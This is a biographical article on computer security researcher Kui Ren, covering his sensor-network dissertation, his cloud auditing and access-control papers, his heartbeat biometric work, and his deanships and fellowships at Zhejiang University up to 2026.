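# Kui Ren: a career in computer security from Worcester Polytechnic Institute to Zhejiang University

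## From chemical engineering to a doctorate in network security, up to 2007

Kui Ren (任奎) is a computer security researcher and a professor at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China. He earned his doctorate at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts in 2007, taught at Illinois Institute of Technology and then the University at Buffalo, and later returned to Zhejiang University, where he had studied. He became dean of its School of Cyber Science and Technology when the university founded the school in 2019, according to the university's team profile, *网络空间安全研究中心团队情况介绍表*. In 2024 the Black Hat security conference's speaker page, *Kui Ren*, also listed him as dean of the university's College of Computer Science and Technology and executive deputy director of its State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security. On 29 July 2026 the university relieved him of both deanships, but he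 stayed on as a professor, the Chinese science news site 科学网 reported in *尹建伟任浙江大学计算机学院院长* (2026).

Another Kui Ren is an applied mathematician at Columbia University, and the two are easy to confuse because they finished American doctorates a year apart. The mathematician studied at Nanjing University, received his PhD from Columbia in 2006 and works on inverse problems in imaging. The Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics made him a Fellow, a selective senior grade of membership (Columbia Engineering, *Kui Ren Named 2026 SIAM Fellow*, 2026).

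### The road to Worcester

Kui Ren holds a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering and a master's in materials science and engineering, both from Zhejiang University, according to a University at Buffalo release by Welch (2016), *Kui Ren named IEEE Fellow*.

In the acknowledgements of his dissertation, *Communication Security in Wireless Sensor Networks*, Ren (2007) credits Junren Gan with introducing him to modern cryptography and network security. Gan was his supervisor at the Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology (SIMIT), part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Robert H. Deng then gave him research training at the Institute for Infocomm Research (I2R) in Singapore, and Kwangjo Kim gave him a chance to study at the Information and Communications University (ICU) in Korea. Ren then went to Worcester, where he finished a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering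 in three years. His adviser was Wenjing Lou, with whom he later worked on the security of cloud data.

### Four goals and very little memory

A wireless sensor network consists of many small, cheap, battery-powered devices that measure their surroundings and send the data by radio, usually to a base station. Ren says such a network needs four things. Authenticity means a sensor can verify who sent a message. Integrity means nobody can alter a message in transit without detection. Confidentiality means outsiders cannot read it. Availability means the network keeps working while someone tries to jam, flood or disconnect it.

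Cryptography has standard tools for the first three. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. It changes if the data change, and with a good hash function nobody can work backwards from it to the data. A digital signature is a value made with a secret key that anyone with the matching public key can check, so it provides both authenticity and integrity. A message authentication code, a short tag computed from the message and a secret key, does the same job with far less computation when two parties already share that key. Encryption provides confidentiality.

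All of this is routine on a laptop, but a low-end sensor of the time had an 8-bit processor and less than 4 kilobytes (KB) of data memory, which had to hold every key. Each transmitted byte drained the battery. Worse, the sensors were left unattended with no protection against tampering, so an attacker could pick one up and read out its secrets. Any design therefore had to work even with some hostile devices inside the network, holding valid keys.

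### Checking many users with a Bloom filter

The dissertation's first study concerns broadcasts from doctors, vehicles or soldiers that move through a sensor network and send it queries. The usual method, µTESLA, attaches an authentication code to each message and discloses the key for that code only in the next time interval, so the sensors have to store the message until then. Ren saw a serious flaw in this, because an attacker can label any bogus message as belonging to the current interval. The sensors will store it and forward it across the whole network, using up battery power before they can tell that it is false.

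Signatures remove the vulnerability because a sensor can check them immediately. Many researchers had thought them too demanding for sensors, but Ren cites measurements of 1.61 seconds for one check on an 8-bit processor, which is slow but feasible. Sensors must also know which public keys belong to legitimate users. Each user can attach a certificate (the base station's signature on the user's key), but this adds 128 bytes to every message and requires two signature checks. Alternatively, each sensor can store all the users' identities and keys, but at 22 bytes per user, 5 KB of memory holds only 232 users.

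A Bloom filter stores the same list in less space. It is a row of m bits, all initially 0. To enter a key, the base station runs it through k different hash functions, each of which gives one position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. A sensor that receives a message hashes the sender's key the same way and checks the bits at the k positions. If any of them is 0, the key is not on the list. If all are 1, the sensor accepts the key and then checks the signature.

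The filter never turns away a listed key, but it sometimes lets in a stranger whose positions happen to be 1 already. After n keys, the chance that a given bit is still 0 is about e^(−kn/m), so a stranger finds all k positions set with probability

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

With 10 bits per key and 7 hash functions, e^(−0.7) is about 0.497, so roughly half the bits are 1, and 0.503 to the seventh power is 0.008, or about 0.8%. A thousand users fit into 1.25 KB, compared with 22 KB for the full list.

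An error rate of 0.8%, acceptable for many purposes, is too high here because an attacker can generate new key pairs until one passes, which would take about 120 attempts. Ren therefore uses more bits per key. With the best choice of k, the error rate is 0.6185^(m/n). Even at 64 bits per key, he estimates that an attacker with 100,000 specialised chips, costing at least a million dollars, would find a passing key in about 13 hours. For military use he recommends 92 bits per key, which lowers the error rate to 6.36 × 10⁻²⁰ and raises the expected number of attempts to about 2^64.

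That security removes most of the saving. The filter is almost eighteen times smaller than the full list at 10 bits, but slightly more than half its size at 92 bits, where 9.8 KB holds 869 users instead of 454. In a later chapter, Ren assumes that a low-end sensor has less than half that much data memory, so the filter would have to be kept in other storage or serve fewer people.

The filter scheme adds 54 bytes to a message instead of 128, partly because it uses a kind of signature that carries up to ten bytes of the message. Ren calculates that broadcasting one 20-byte message through 15,000 sensors uses 1.18 kilojoules, compared with 2.20 with certificates. To remove a user, the base station keeps a version of the filter with counters in place of bits and broadcasts only the positions that change, which takes 52 to 68 bytes for a network with 1,000 users.

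An attacker can still overhear a valid public key and attach it to forged messages, forcing nearby sensors to run the computationally demanding signature check before discarding them. Ren concedes that every public-key scheme has this weakness. He proposes that a sensor alert the base station after several failed checks in a row, which keeps the damage local but does not prevent it.

### Tying keys to places

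The second study covers traffic in the other direction, from the sensors to the base station. Most designs of the time secured each radio hop separately, so an attacker who captured one relay could read and change everything that passed through it. Some designs required several sensors to endorse a report, but in two of these, an attacker who captured enough sensors could invent events anywhere in the monitored area. In all the designs Ren compares, a single captured sensor could block a genuine report by adding a wrong code to it.

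Ren's solution, LEDS (location-aware end-to-end data security), divides the terrain into square cells. Each sensor holds a secret key shared only with the base station, a cell key shared with the other sensors in its cell, and a few authentication keys shared with cells along the route to the base station. All these keys are hashes of a master key together with the cell's coordinates, so an attacker who takes keys from one cell can't use them to fake an event in another.

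Two numbers govern a report: T is how many sensors must endorse it, and t is how many correct endorsements are enough. With (t, T) = (4, 5), the steps are these:

1. Five sensors in the cell settle on one report and encrypt it with the cell key.
2. They cut the encrypted report into four parts and use these as the coefficients of a cubic polynomial. Each sensor evaluates the polynomial at its own secret key, and the result is its share. Four points fix a cubic, so the base station, which has all the secret keys, can rebuild the report from any four correct shares.
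3. The sensors add six authentication codes for cells further along the route. Each cell on the way checks the code meant for it, removes it and appends a new one for a cell six steps ahead. It replaces a wrong code with a zero, and drops the report only when too few valid codes are left.

Every sensor in the next cell receives the report and can forward it, so one hostile relay cannot block it.

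Ren calculates this for 10,000 sensors, ten to a cell, with an attacker who captures them at random. Secrecy fails first, because one captured sensor reveals its cell key, so 500 captures expose the reports of 40% of the cells. Forging is much harder because it takes four captured sensors in the same cell. Even with 1,750 captures, the attacker can forge reports in only about 10% of the cells. The attacker needs at least 600 captures to silence 10% of the cells, compared with about 100 in the earlier designs. Lowering t to 3 would make silencing even harder, but three captured sensors in a cell would then be enough to forge a report.

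An attacker who can choose targets does better. Four sensors from one cell are enough to fake events there, and one sensor from each of the 1,000 cells exposes every report in the network. The percentages come from probability formulas rather than a working network, and the assumptions behind them are generous. They assume that the sensors stay in place, that each cell has at least five of them, and that nobody attacks while mobile robots tour the field after deployment to locate each sensor and load its keys. The last assumption matters a great deal because the leading robot carries both master keys, and anyone who seized it could compute every key in the network. Ren mentions an alternative without robots, in which sensors receive key material in advance and find their own positions.

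The extra radio traffic is small, about 15 bytes on a 36-byte report, partly because each authentication code is only one byte long. A random guess at a code that short has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Ren presents this as a tradeoff between security and performance, and a cautious operator might well choose longer codes.

### Growing many keys from a few

Ren is more pessimistic about the hardware in the third study, which covers how neighbouring sensors come to share a key. In the first study he argued that sensors can manage public-key cryptography, but here he calls secret keys loaded in advance "possibly the only practical approach". The two positions are in tension, though they don't quite contradict each other, since checking an occasional signature is less work than setting up keys with every neighbour. The third study is also the older work. Ren, Zeng and Lou (2006) had published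 it the year before as a journal article, *A new approach for random key pre-distribution in large-scale wireless sensor networks*.

They improved a method that Laurent Eschenauer and Virgil Gligor proposed in 2002. Before deployment, each sensor receives a random set of keys from a large pool, and two neighbours that share a key use it. If they share none, they set one up through other sensors. In a network of 10,000 sensors, each has to store at least 200 keys, which take up almost half its memory. Capturing a sensor also exposes its keys, which other pairs of sensors may be relying on.

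Ren and colleagues build the pool from chains of keys. Each chain starts from a public seed and a secret generation key. A keyed hash, which nobody can compute without the generation key, turns the seed into the first key, the first key into the second, and so on. A sensor that stores the generation key can compute the whole chain when it needs to. Each sensor receives a few generation keys and some single keys from other chains. When one sensor has a single key and its neighbour has the generation key for that chain, the neighbour computes the single key and the two have a link.

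In one of their settings, the pool has 100,000 keys in 2,500 chains of 40. A sensor stores 90 items (10 generation keys, 79 single keys and the seed) but can produce 479 keys. Two neighbours then have an even chance of sharing a key. With plain random keys and the same storage, the pool would have to be much smaller, about 11,800 keys, to give the same chance.

The protection against capture comes from that difference in pool size. One captured sensor exposes 0.76% of the small pool and 0.48% of the large one; after 50 captures, the losses are about 32% and 21%. A thief who steals a generation key gets all 40 keys in its chain, whereas a single key reveals no others because deriving them requires the generation key. Stolen generation keys account for more than four fifths of the loss, so a sensor cannot rely on them alone. Ren and colleagues found that storage could fall from about 260 keys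 to 30, but they advise against going that far because security against capture becomes poor. They estimate that storage can be cut by around half at similar security.

They also tested a stricter version that required neighbours to share two keys. With 90 stored items, an attacker had to capture 50 sensors to break 10% of the remaining links, compared with 25 under the earlier two-key scheme by Haowen Chan, Adrian Perrig and Dawn Song.

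Ren ended his dissertation with a short list of problems he had left open. One was privacy, which he thought sensor-network research rarely considered. Another was the security of stored data, since he had dealt almost entirely with data in transit. He and Lou worked on stored data next, but in the cloud rather than on sensors.

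## Illinois Institute of Technology and the University at Buffalo, 2007 to about 2018

Soon after his doctorate, Ren took his first faculty post, in electrical and computer engineering at Illinois Institute of Technology (IIT) in Chicago. By August 2008 his research group, the UbiSeC Lab, had a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for data security in sensor networks, according to the lab's news page. In September 2011 the governor of Illinois appointed him to the state's Internet Privacy Task Force. In May 2012 IIT promoted him early from assistant to associate professor, with tenure. That autumn he moved to the computer science department at the University at Buffalo, part of the State University of New York (SUNY), as an associate professor.

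He was still an associate professor in January 2016, according to Welch. By September 2017 he held a named chair as SUNY Empire Innovation Professor, the title given in Potter's *Goodbye, login. Hello, heart scan* (2017). He led an NSF grant at Buffalo that ran until July 2018. By May 2019 he was a professor at Zhejiang University, according to Zhejiang University of Technology's talk notice *5月30日浙江大学任奎学术报告预告* (2019).

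### Auditing data that someone else holds

Ren made his name with research on customers' loss of control over files they store in the cloud. A customer who uploads files to a cloud provider and deletes the originals can no longer see whether the provider still has them. Hardware failures and hackers can destroy data, and the provider has a reason to hide the loss. It might even delete files that nobody opens to save space. The customer could check by downloading everything, but this is slow and expensive for a large collection.

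Public auditing gives the job to an outside checker, who verifies that the data are intact without downloading them. Earlier schemes could already do this, but they allowed the auditor to work out the contents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Privacy-Preserving Public Auditing for Data Storage Security in Cloud Computing*, tried to stop that leak. The authors were Cong Wang and Qian Wang, both students in Ren's lab, with Ren and his former adviser, Wenjing Lou. They soon replaced the scheme with a stronger one, written with Sherman Chow of the University of Waterloo. An audit in the new version, by Wang, Chow and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving Public Auditing for Secure Cloud Storage*, goes like this:

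1. The customer cuts the file into blocks and treats each block mᵢ as a number below a large prime p. The customer also picks a secret number x and publishes v = g^x. The tag for block i is σᵢ = (H(name, i) · u^(mᵢ))^x, where g and u are fixed public values and H is a hash of the file's name and the block's position. Nobody can make a valid tag without x. The customer uploads the blocks and tags and deletes the local copy.
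2. The auditor picks c blocks at random, picks a random multiplier νᵢ for each, and sends the list to the server.
3. The server multiplies each chosen block by its multiplier and adds up the results, which gives μ′ = Σνᵢmᵢ. It also raises each tag to the power νᵢ and multiplies the tags together to get σ. Because of how the customer built the tags, σ is a valid tag for the sum, so one number and one tag stand in for all c blocks.
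4. To hide μ′, the server picks a random number r and computes R = e(u, v)^r. It hashes R to get a number γ, and sends the auditor μ = r + γμ′ (modulo p) together with σ and R.
5. The auditor hashes R to get γ and checks that R · e(σ^γ, g) = e((ΠH(name, i)^(νᵢ))^γ · u^μ, v).

The function e is a pairing, so e(u^a, v^b) = e(u, v)^(ab). This lets the auditor compare exponents without knowing them. On the left of the check, R contributes r and the combined tag contributes γμ′, while on the right μ contributes their sum. A server that has lost one of the chosen blocks can't compute a μ′ that fits the tag. It also can't pick a mask that cancels the error, because it has to fix r before it learns γ.

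The tags come from earlier work by Shacham and Waters, and the mask in step 4 is new. Suppose a file has two blocks, 5 and 8, and the server returns μ′ unmasked. An auditor who sends the multipliers (1, 1) and then (1, 2) gets 13 and then 21. The difference, 8, is the second block, and subtracting it from 13 gives the first. With c blocks, c different challenges give c equations in c unknowns, so the same method works. With the mask, every answer adds a new unknown r, so the auditor never has enough equations to solve for the blocks.

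The auditor saves work by checking a random sample of blocks. If a fraction t of the blocks is bad, a sample of c blocks includes at least one bad one with probability 1 − (1 − t)^c. When 1% of the blocks are bad, the auditor finds the damage about 95% of the time with 300 blocks and 99% of the time with 460. These probabilities don't depend on the size of the file. A one-gigabyte file has about 50 million blocks of 20 bytes, and 460 of them come to 9 kilobytes.

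Smaller losses are harder to detect. If only 0.1% of the blocks are bad, 460 samples will detect the damage 37% of the time, and they will almost certainly miss a single lost block. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers who want more protection add an error-correcting code before uploading, so that small losses can be repaired.

They timed the audit with an ordinary workstation as the auditor and a rented Amazon machine as the server. For 460 blocks, the server needed 335 milliseconds and the auditor 531. For 300 blocks, the times were 219 and 358 milliseconds. Masking accounts for only about 2 milliseconds on the server and 4 for the auditor. It lengthens the proof from 40 bytes to 160, but the length stays the same no matter how many blocks the auditor samples.

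The demanding step is tagging the data before the first audit. Each tag is as long as its block, so the tags double the storage, and the workstation could tag only about 9 kilobytes of data a second. At that rate, a gigabyte takes more than 30 hours. Putting ten pieces of data under one tag reduces the extra storage to 10% and nearly halves the time, but it lengthens the proof to 1,420 bytes. Wang and colleagues point out that the customer tags each file only once and can split the work among processor cores, but the time needed would still have put off anyone with a large archive.

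An auditor with many customers can also merge their audits. A merged check of K files needs K + 1 pairings, which are slow to compute, instead of 2K. In practice this saved only a little over 15% of the auditor's time per file, since the rest of the work remains. One bad answer makes the whole merged check fail, and the auditor then has to halve the batch repeatedly to find it. Even with about 18% of the answers bad, this was still faster than separate audits.

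### The flaw in the first version

Xu and colleagues showed that a server could change a customer's data and still pass the audit in the 2010 version, according to *On the Security of A Remote Cloud Storage Integrity Checking Protocol* (2019). That version had offered only heuristic arguments for its security. Wang and colleagues had posted the version with Chow by April 2010, a month after the conference, and called it "a complete rewrite". It has formal proofs, though these treat the hash as a perfectly random function, a common idealisation in cryptography. As of May 2011, the earlier version was the most accessed paper from the 2010 conference in IEEE's online library, according to the UbiSeC Lab.

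Worku and colleagues also judged the first version insecure, called the second inefficient and proposed a replacement. Chen and Chou (2014), in *Crypto-analyses on “secure and efficient privacy-preserving public auditing scheme for cloud storage”*, then found a way to forge proofs in the replacement, and Liu, Chen and colleagues also found it unsound.

The rewrite lets an auditor who can guess the contents of the sampled blocks test the guess against σ. Guessing is hopeless for random data, which has roughly 2^160 possible sums, but real files are often predictable. Wang and colleagues therefore add a slightly slower variant that also masks the tag. The audit also depends on a secure connection between server and auditor. Otherwise, someone who altered stored blocks by known amounts could intercept the server's answer and subtract the effect from μ, and the audit would pass.

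Files that change pose another problem because each tag depends on its block's position, so inserting one block would invalidate the tags of all the blocks after it. For these files, the customer instead makes the tags from the blocks' contents and records the blocks' order in a tree of hashes. The server must then send the auditor a hash of every sampled block. Wang and colleagues say this preserves privacy, but it makes the blocks' contents easier to guess, since an auditor can test one block at a time.

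### Who can read what, and how access ends

Auditing does not stop the provider or other outsiders from reading the files. Shucheng Yu and Lou, both at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, addressed that problem with Cong Wang and Ren in a second paper at the same conference, *Achieving Secure, Scalable, and Fine-grained Data Access Control in Cloud Computing* (2010). Their example is a medical centre that keeps its records in the cloud and wants doctors, researchers and patients to see different parts of them. The centre can encrypt the records, but then it has to get the right keys to the right people. Attaching a list of authorised readers to each file works for a small group but becomes unwieldy for a large one.

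Yu and colleagues use attribute-based encryption, an existing technique. The owner labels each file with attributes, such as "cardiology", "2009" and "Illinois". Each reader gets a secret key containing a rule, such as "cardiology AND (Illinois OR Ohio)", and the key opens a file only if the file's labels satisfy the rule. To save computation, the owner encrypts the file itself with an ordinary random key and uses the attribute method only for that short key. The amount of computation depends on the number of labels, not the number of readers, and the owner can admit a new reader without changing any files.

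Removing a reader is harder because other people's keys depend on the same attributes. The owner finds the smallest set of attributes without which the departing reader's rule cannot be met. In the example this is "cardiology" alone. Each attribute has a secret number t. For each one in this set, the owner replaces t with a new number t′, sends the provider the ratio t′/t, and can then go offline. An encrypted file contains g^(ts) for that attribute, where s is random. Raising this to the power t′/t gives g^(t′s), so the provider can update the file without decrypting it. The provider uses the inverse ratio to update the remaining readers' keys.

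For this, the server has to store parts of the readers' keys. Yu and colleagues therefore add a dummy attribute to every file and every rule, and only the reader holds the matching part of the key. The server stores all the other parts but can't open a file without that one. The server also puts off the work until somebody requests a file, then multiplies together the ratios from several removals and applies the result once.

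All this assumes that the provider follows the protocol, even though it may try to learn about the data. The assumption matters most when a reader leaves, because a provider that has the ratios could also update that reader's key and restore their access. The efficiency claims are less well supported than those for auditing, because Yu and colleagues count the operations but do not time them.

### The UbiSeC Lab and a heartbeat as a password

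Ren's Ubiquitous Security and Privacy Research Laboratory (UbiSeC Lab) moved with him to Buffalo. It worked on the security of cloud computing, wireless networks and electricity grids. According to the lab, its funders were the NSF, the US Department of Energy, the Air Force Research Laboratory, Amazon, Microsoft, and research councils in mainland China and Hong Kong. Amazon had supported the group since March 2010. By 2016 Ren was also working on wearable devices.

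*Cardiac Scan*, presented in 2017 by Lin, Song and colleagues, describes a system that identifies people by the way their hearts move. Wenyao Xu, also at Buffalo, led the project, and Ren was one of six authors. The system keeps checking a user's identity after login, which a password does not do. A small radar sends out a 2.4-gigahertz signal, and the motion of the heart shifts the phase of the echo. Software uses that shift to reconstruct the heart's movement as a curve over time. It marks five points on the curve and measures the four time gaps and four changes in displacement between them. It then divides the gaps by the length of the heartbeat, so that a faster pulse does not make the user look like someone else.

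Lin and colleagues tested 78 healthy people sitting a metre from the radar. Using four heartbeats, the system had a balanced accuracy of 98.61%, which is the average of how often it accepted the owner and how often it rejected everyone else. At the setting where it was equally likely to reject the owner and accept someone else, its error rate (the equal error rate) was 4.42%.

That would be poor for a single login, but the system repeats the check every five seconds, so an impostor who passes once is soon checked again. To avoid annoying the owner, it locks the computer only after two rejections in a row. None of the 78 people got locked out in a 40-minute session. Accuracy held steady over two months for 40 of them. The system also rejected a mechanical actuator that imitated the heart motion of 12 people.

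The results were weaker after tasks that ranged from meditation to intensive exercise. Balanced accuracy was between 92.9% and 95.5%, and the equal error rate roughly doubled, to between 8.4% and 9.2%. Lin and colleagues conclude that emotional state has no effect. The results were indeed about as poor after calm tasks as after stressful ones, but they were clearly worse after every task than in the main test.

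Xu told Potter that an airport device could monitor someone up to 30 metres away. The radar in the study had an effective range of two metres, and Lin and colleagues had not yet tested anyone with heart disease or a pacemaker.

### Honors up to 2018

The NSF gave Ren a CAREER Award, its grant for promising young faculty, in January 2011. It was worth $498,679 over five years, IIT Magazine reported. The project's three aims were keyword search in encrypted files, data sharing with fine-grained access control, and private auditing of stored data, according to the abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants. Two of these continued work from the 2010 papers. Ren took the project to Buffalo, where it ran from August 2012 to July 2018, according to the research directory CPS-VO.

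In October 2011, while Ren was still at IIT, he and his co-authors won the Best Paper Award at the IEEE International Conference on Network Protocols (ICNP) for "Anti-jamming Communication in Cognitive Radio Networks with Unknown Channel Statistics". In May 2012 he received the Research Excellence Award for junior faculty from IIT and Sigma Xi, a scientific honor society. At Buffalo he became a Distinguished Lecturer of IEEE's Vehicular Technology Society in 2014, and the engineering school named him its Senior Researcher of the Year in 2015.

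The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) made Ren a Fellow in its 2016 class "for contributions to security and privacy in cloud computing and wireless networks". The citation covers both the sensor-network research that began with his dissertation and his later cloud research. He had been a Senior Member, the grade required of candidates, since March 2011. Candidates also need a nomination and references from existing Fellows, and IEEE's board makes the final decision on a committee's advice. Welch noted that IEEE selects less than 0.1% of its voting members each year. Ren was 37, and his department chair, Chunming Qiao, called him "perhaps one of the youngest IEEE Fellows in years".

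In 2017 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) named him a Distinguished Member, a grade below the fellowship he received later. He also shared best paper awards at two IEEE conferences in 2017, ICDCS and IWQoS, and at ACM's ASIACCS in 2018, according to Zhejiang University of Technology. In 2018 he received the Chancellor's Award for Excellence from the State University of New York, Buffalo's parent university, according to the University at Buffalo library.

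## Return to Zhejiang University and the deanships, from about 2018

科学网 reported in July 2026 that Ren became a Qiushi Chair Professor at Zhejiang University in 2018. The month is uncertain. His NSF grant at Buffalo ran until July 2018, and the State University of New York gave him an award that year, so he may have spent part of 2018 in Buffalo or held both posts for a while. The talk notice from Zhejiang University of Technology shows that he had moved by late May 2019.

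His work for Zhejiang may have begun earlier. The university founded a cybersecurity research center in 2017, and Ren appears as its director on a university faculty list. The honorary director is Whitfield Diffie, who shared the Turing Award for inventing public-key cryptography. In 2021 Ren spoke of the institute "that I founded at Zhejiang University", apparently meaning this center. But in September 2017 he still held his named chair at Buffalo. He either helped set up the center from the United States or took it over soon after it opened.

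Zhejiang University's page *School of Cyber Science and Technology*, stored in December 2025, has "Selected for National High-Level Talent Program" under Ren's name, which may bear on how the university recruited him. The page does not identify the program.

At least two younger researchers also moved from Buffalo to Zhejiang. Zhan Qin finished a doctorate at Buffalo in 2017, taught briefly in Texas and joined Zhejiang in 2018. He later became vice dean of the School of Cyber Science and Technology. Zhongjie Ba finished his doctorate at Buffalo in 2019 and joined Zhejiang in 2020.

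### The School

Zhejiang University had taught information security as a specialty since 2012, and in 2016 it was among the first Chinese universities allowed to award graduate degrees in cybersecurity. It added the School in 2019, with Ren as dean. The School's fields are data security and privacy, software and hardware security, AI security, and network and communications security.

Four versions of the university's team profile show roughly how the team grew. They are undated, but the latest events they mention suggest they are from about 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

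| Profile | Researchers named | National and provincial projects | Patents granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2022 | 21 | over 30 | 21 |
| About 2023 | 29 | over 50 | 53 |
| About 2024 | 32 | over 50 | over 60 |
| About 2025 | 35 | over 80 | over 110 |

The number of named researchers is the most reliable column, though it leaves out some staff. The 2024 profile lists 32 people by name but gives a total teaching staff of over 40, along with 110 doctoral and 139 master's students. The project and patent figures are harder to compare because those from 2022 and 2023 cover only the previous three years, and the later ones have no stated period.

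The number of papers in the top tier of the China Computer Federation's list of journals and conferences appears to rise from over 180 in 2024 to over 410 in 2025. Most of the increase probably comes from a change in counting, because the 2024 figure covers only papers in leading security journals and conferences, and the 2025 figure has no such limit.

The School hired mainly young people trained abroad. According to the 2025 profile, their average age was 37 and more than 80% had foreign doctorates. In 2025 the School also hired the more senior Wenliang Du, who had taught at Syracuse University since 2001. More than 1,100 schools in 80 countries use his practical exercises in computer security.

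By the School's own accounts, some of its work reached products. Ba and colleagues showed that an app could eavesdrop on a phone through its accelerometer, a motion sensor that apps could read without asking the user. According to the 2023 profile, this work prompted Google to restrict such sensors in Android. According to the same profile, the School's researchers also checked Chinese operating systems by mathematical proof, and China's crewed space program and high-speed trains use the results. The School also says Huawei uses its methods for detecting faked biometrics in HarmonyOS.

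Huawei has a joint laboratory with the university for system and data security. Ant Group, the payments company behind Alipay, has one for data security and privacy, and Alibaba has one for cybersecurity. By about 2025 the School had more than ten such arrangements, including some with the state-owned carrier China Unicom and the website of the *People's Daily*. Huawei, Alibaba and Ant have also funded Ren's research and used its results. This gives his group real systems to work on, but some of the evidence for the "wide application" of his research comes from companies that paid for it.

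The School also takes part in a research base on international cyberspace governance, the rules that states negotiate for the internet. The base comes under the Ministry of Education and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. All four profiles list it among the School's research platforms, but none describes its work.

### A rise in the rankings

In its 2022 profile, the School reported that CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments, placed it seventh in the world for security and tied with Tsinghua University for first in Asia. The School reported ranking first in the world for 2023 and second for 2024.

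CSRankings counts papers at a short list of selective conferences. It divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors and gives each university its current faculty's shares. A paper with four authors, one of them at Zhejiang, is worth a quarter of a point to Zhejiang. The ranking does not count citations or teaching, or adjust for department size. When researchers change jobs, their earlier papers count toward their new university, so a university that hires as quickly as Zhejiang did will rise even if its researchers publish no faster than before.

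The reported rankings also measure different things, because users of the site choose which fields and years to include. The seventh place was for security alone, whereas the first and second places combined security with mobile computing over three years. Some of the climb may come from that difference.

The Chinese ranking company ShanghaiRanking (软科) ranked the university's information security degree first in the country in 2021, according to the School. It ranked the university third in the wider discipline of cybersecurity in 2022 and fourth in 2024.

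### The State Key Laboratory

In about 2022 Ren directed a provincial laboratory for blockchain and cyberspace governance, and the School was preparing a state key laboratory for "blockchain and digital security". China's central government gives the state key title to laboratories at universities, institutes and companies in fields it considers important to the country, and the title brings public money and prestige. By about 2023 the new laboratory existed, with "data security" in its name instead of "digital security", and Ren was a deputy director. Zhejiang University called him executive deputy director in a headline dated 15 June 2024, a title that usually goes to the deputy who handles daily business.

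A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Each block of entries contains a hash of the block before it, so changing an old entry changes that block's hash and breaks the link to the next block. On many blockchains the entries are public, so investigators can follow money between accounts, although they may not know who owns the accounts. The School has built a system that monitors digital-currency transactions to trace funds and detect money laundering.

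Data security covers more than keeping outsiders away from files. In a 2024 talk at IEEE ICCC, a communications conference, Ren named several techniques that let people use data without seeing all of it. One is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. Formally, a method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

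P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S].

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the result about whether a particular record was in the data.

Qin works on a version called local differential privacy, in which people add the noise themselves before handing over their data. The oldest example is a survey about something embarrassing. Each person tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes will say yes with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no will do so with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A single response doesn't prove what that person's true answer is, but the surveyor can still estimate the total. If the true answer is yes for a share p of the people, the expected share of yes responses is 1/4 + p/2, so 35% yes responses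 point to a true figure of 20%.

The noise makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people, the standard error in this example is 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone told the truth.

Secure multi-party computation, another technique in Ren's talk, deals with organisations that want a joint result but won't show each other their data. Suppose three hospitals with 12, 30 and 8 cases of a disease want only the total:

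1. Each hospital splits its number into three random parts that add up to it. The first uses 40, −35 and 7, the second −10, 25 and 15, and the third 3, 9 and −4.
2. Each keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. The first hospital ends up with 40, −10 and 3, the second with −35, 25 and 9, and the third with 7, 15 and −4.
3. Each announces the sum of what it holds: 33, −1 and 18. These add up to 50, the correct total.

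No hospital has seen another's count. Two of them together could still work out the third's by subtracting their own counts from the total, and no protocol that reveals the total can prevent this. Real systems use a fixed range of numbers that wraps around like a clock, so that a single part reveals nothing about the size of the original count.

The one base that the laboratory runs with a local government is a research institute in Hangzhou's Binjiang district. In August 2024 the institute listed its fields as blockchain, data security, "data intelligence" and Web3 (online services built on blockchains). Ren was a deputy head of its management committee. The institute also tests AI systems and has released a platform for this called AIcert.

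### The College, and a new post in 2026

The College of Computer Science and Technology (the College) is separate from the School and older, though many of the School's staff belong to both. According to Zhejiang University, in January 2021 Ren was dean of the School and vice dean of the College, whose dean was Gang Chen. The 2023 profile still lists him only as dean of the School. By August 2024 he was dean of the College.

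He remained dean of the School after becoming dean of the College, though his biographies from then on tend to mention the College and leave out the School. The page stored in December 2025 still lists him as dean of the School, and the College's statement of July 2026, which 科学网 republished, shows that he held both offices until the university ended them on the same day. Jianwei Yin succeeded him at the College, but the statement does not name a new dean for the School.

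The change was probably due to a new job. Two weeks earlier, 科学网 had reported that Ren was now a vice president of Hangzhou Dianzi University, a provincial university in the same city, known for electronics. The university's president, Jiming Chen, had left that month to lead Zhejiang University of Technology, and Ren, though a vice president, took charge of the whole administration, with particular responsibility for planning and auditing.

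He kept his professorship after 29 July, so he ended that month as vice president of one university and professor at another. It is unclear whether he is still executive deputy director of the State Key Laboratory. On 15 July, 科学网 listed that post and the headship of Zhejiang University's advanced research institute in Shanghai in his career history, but did not say whether he would keep either. The College's statement mentions neither post.

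### Three more fellowships

On 13 January 2021, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) announced Ren as a 2020 Fellow for his contributions to wireless system security and cloud data security. Kun Zhou, a computer graphics researcher at the College, was in the same class. The grade is for the top 1% of ACM's members. Peers nominate candidates, and a committee reviews their work. Zhejiang University quoted Ren thanking his students and collaborators and describing his motivation as "pursuing innovative research ideas and making real-world impacts".

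ACM's reasons for making him a fellow closely resemble IEEE's five years earlier. The university's announcement listed AI security among his research areas, but ACM did not give it as a reason.

The China Computer Federation, the country's main society for computer scientists, elected him a Fellow in 2022, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes *Science*, elected him one in 2024. Both dates come from 科学网, which gives no reasons for either election. It dates his ACM fellowship to 2021, the year it was announced, so the other two dates may also be announcement years.

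According to the 2022 profile, Ren was the only person in Asia elected an ACM Fellow in security. The claim also appears in the 2023 version but not in later ones. By 2025 it was no longer true even within the School, because Du is also an ACM Fellow.

### Prizes in China

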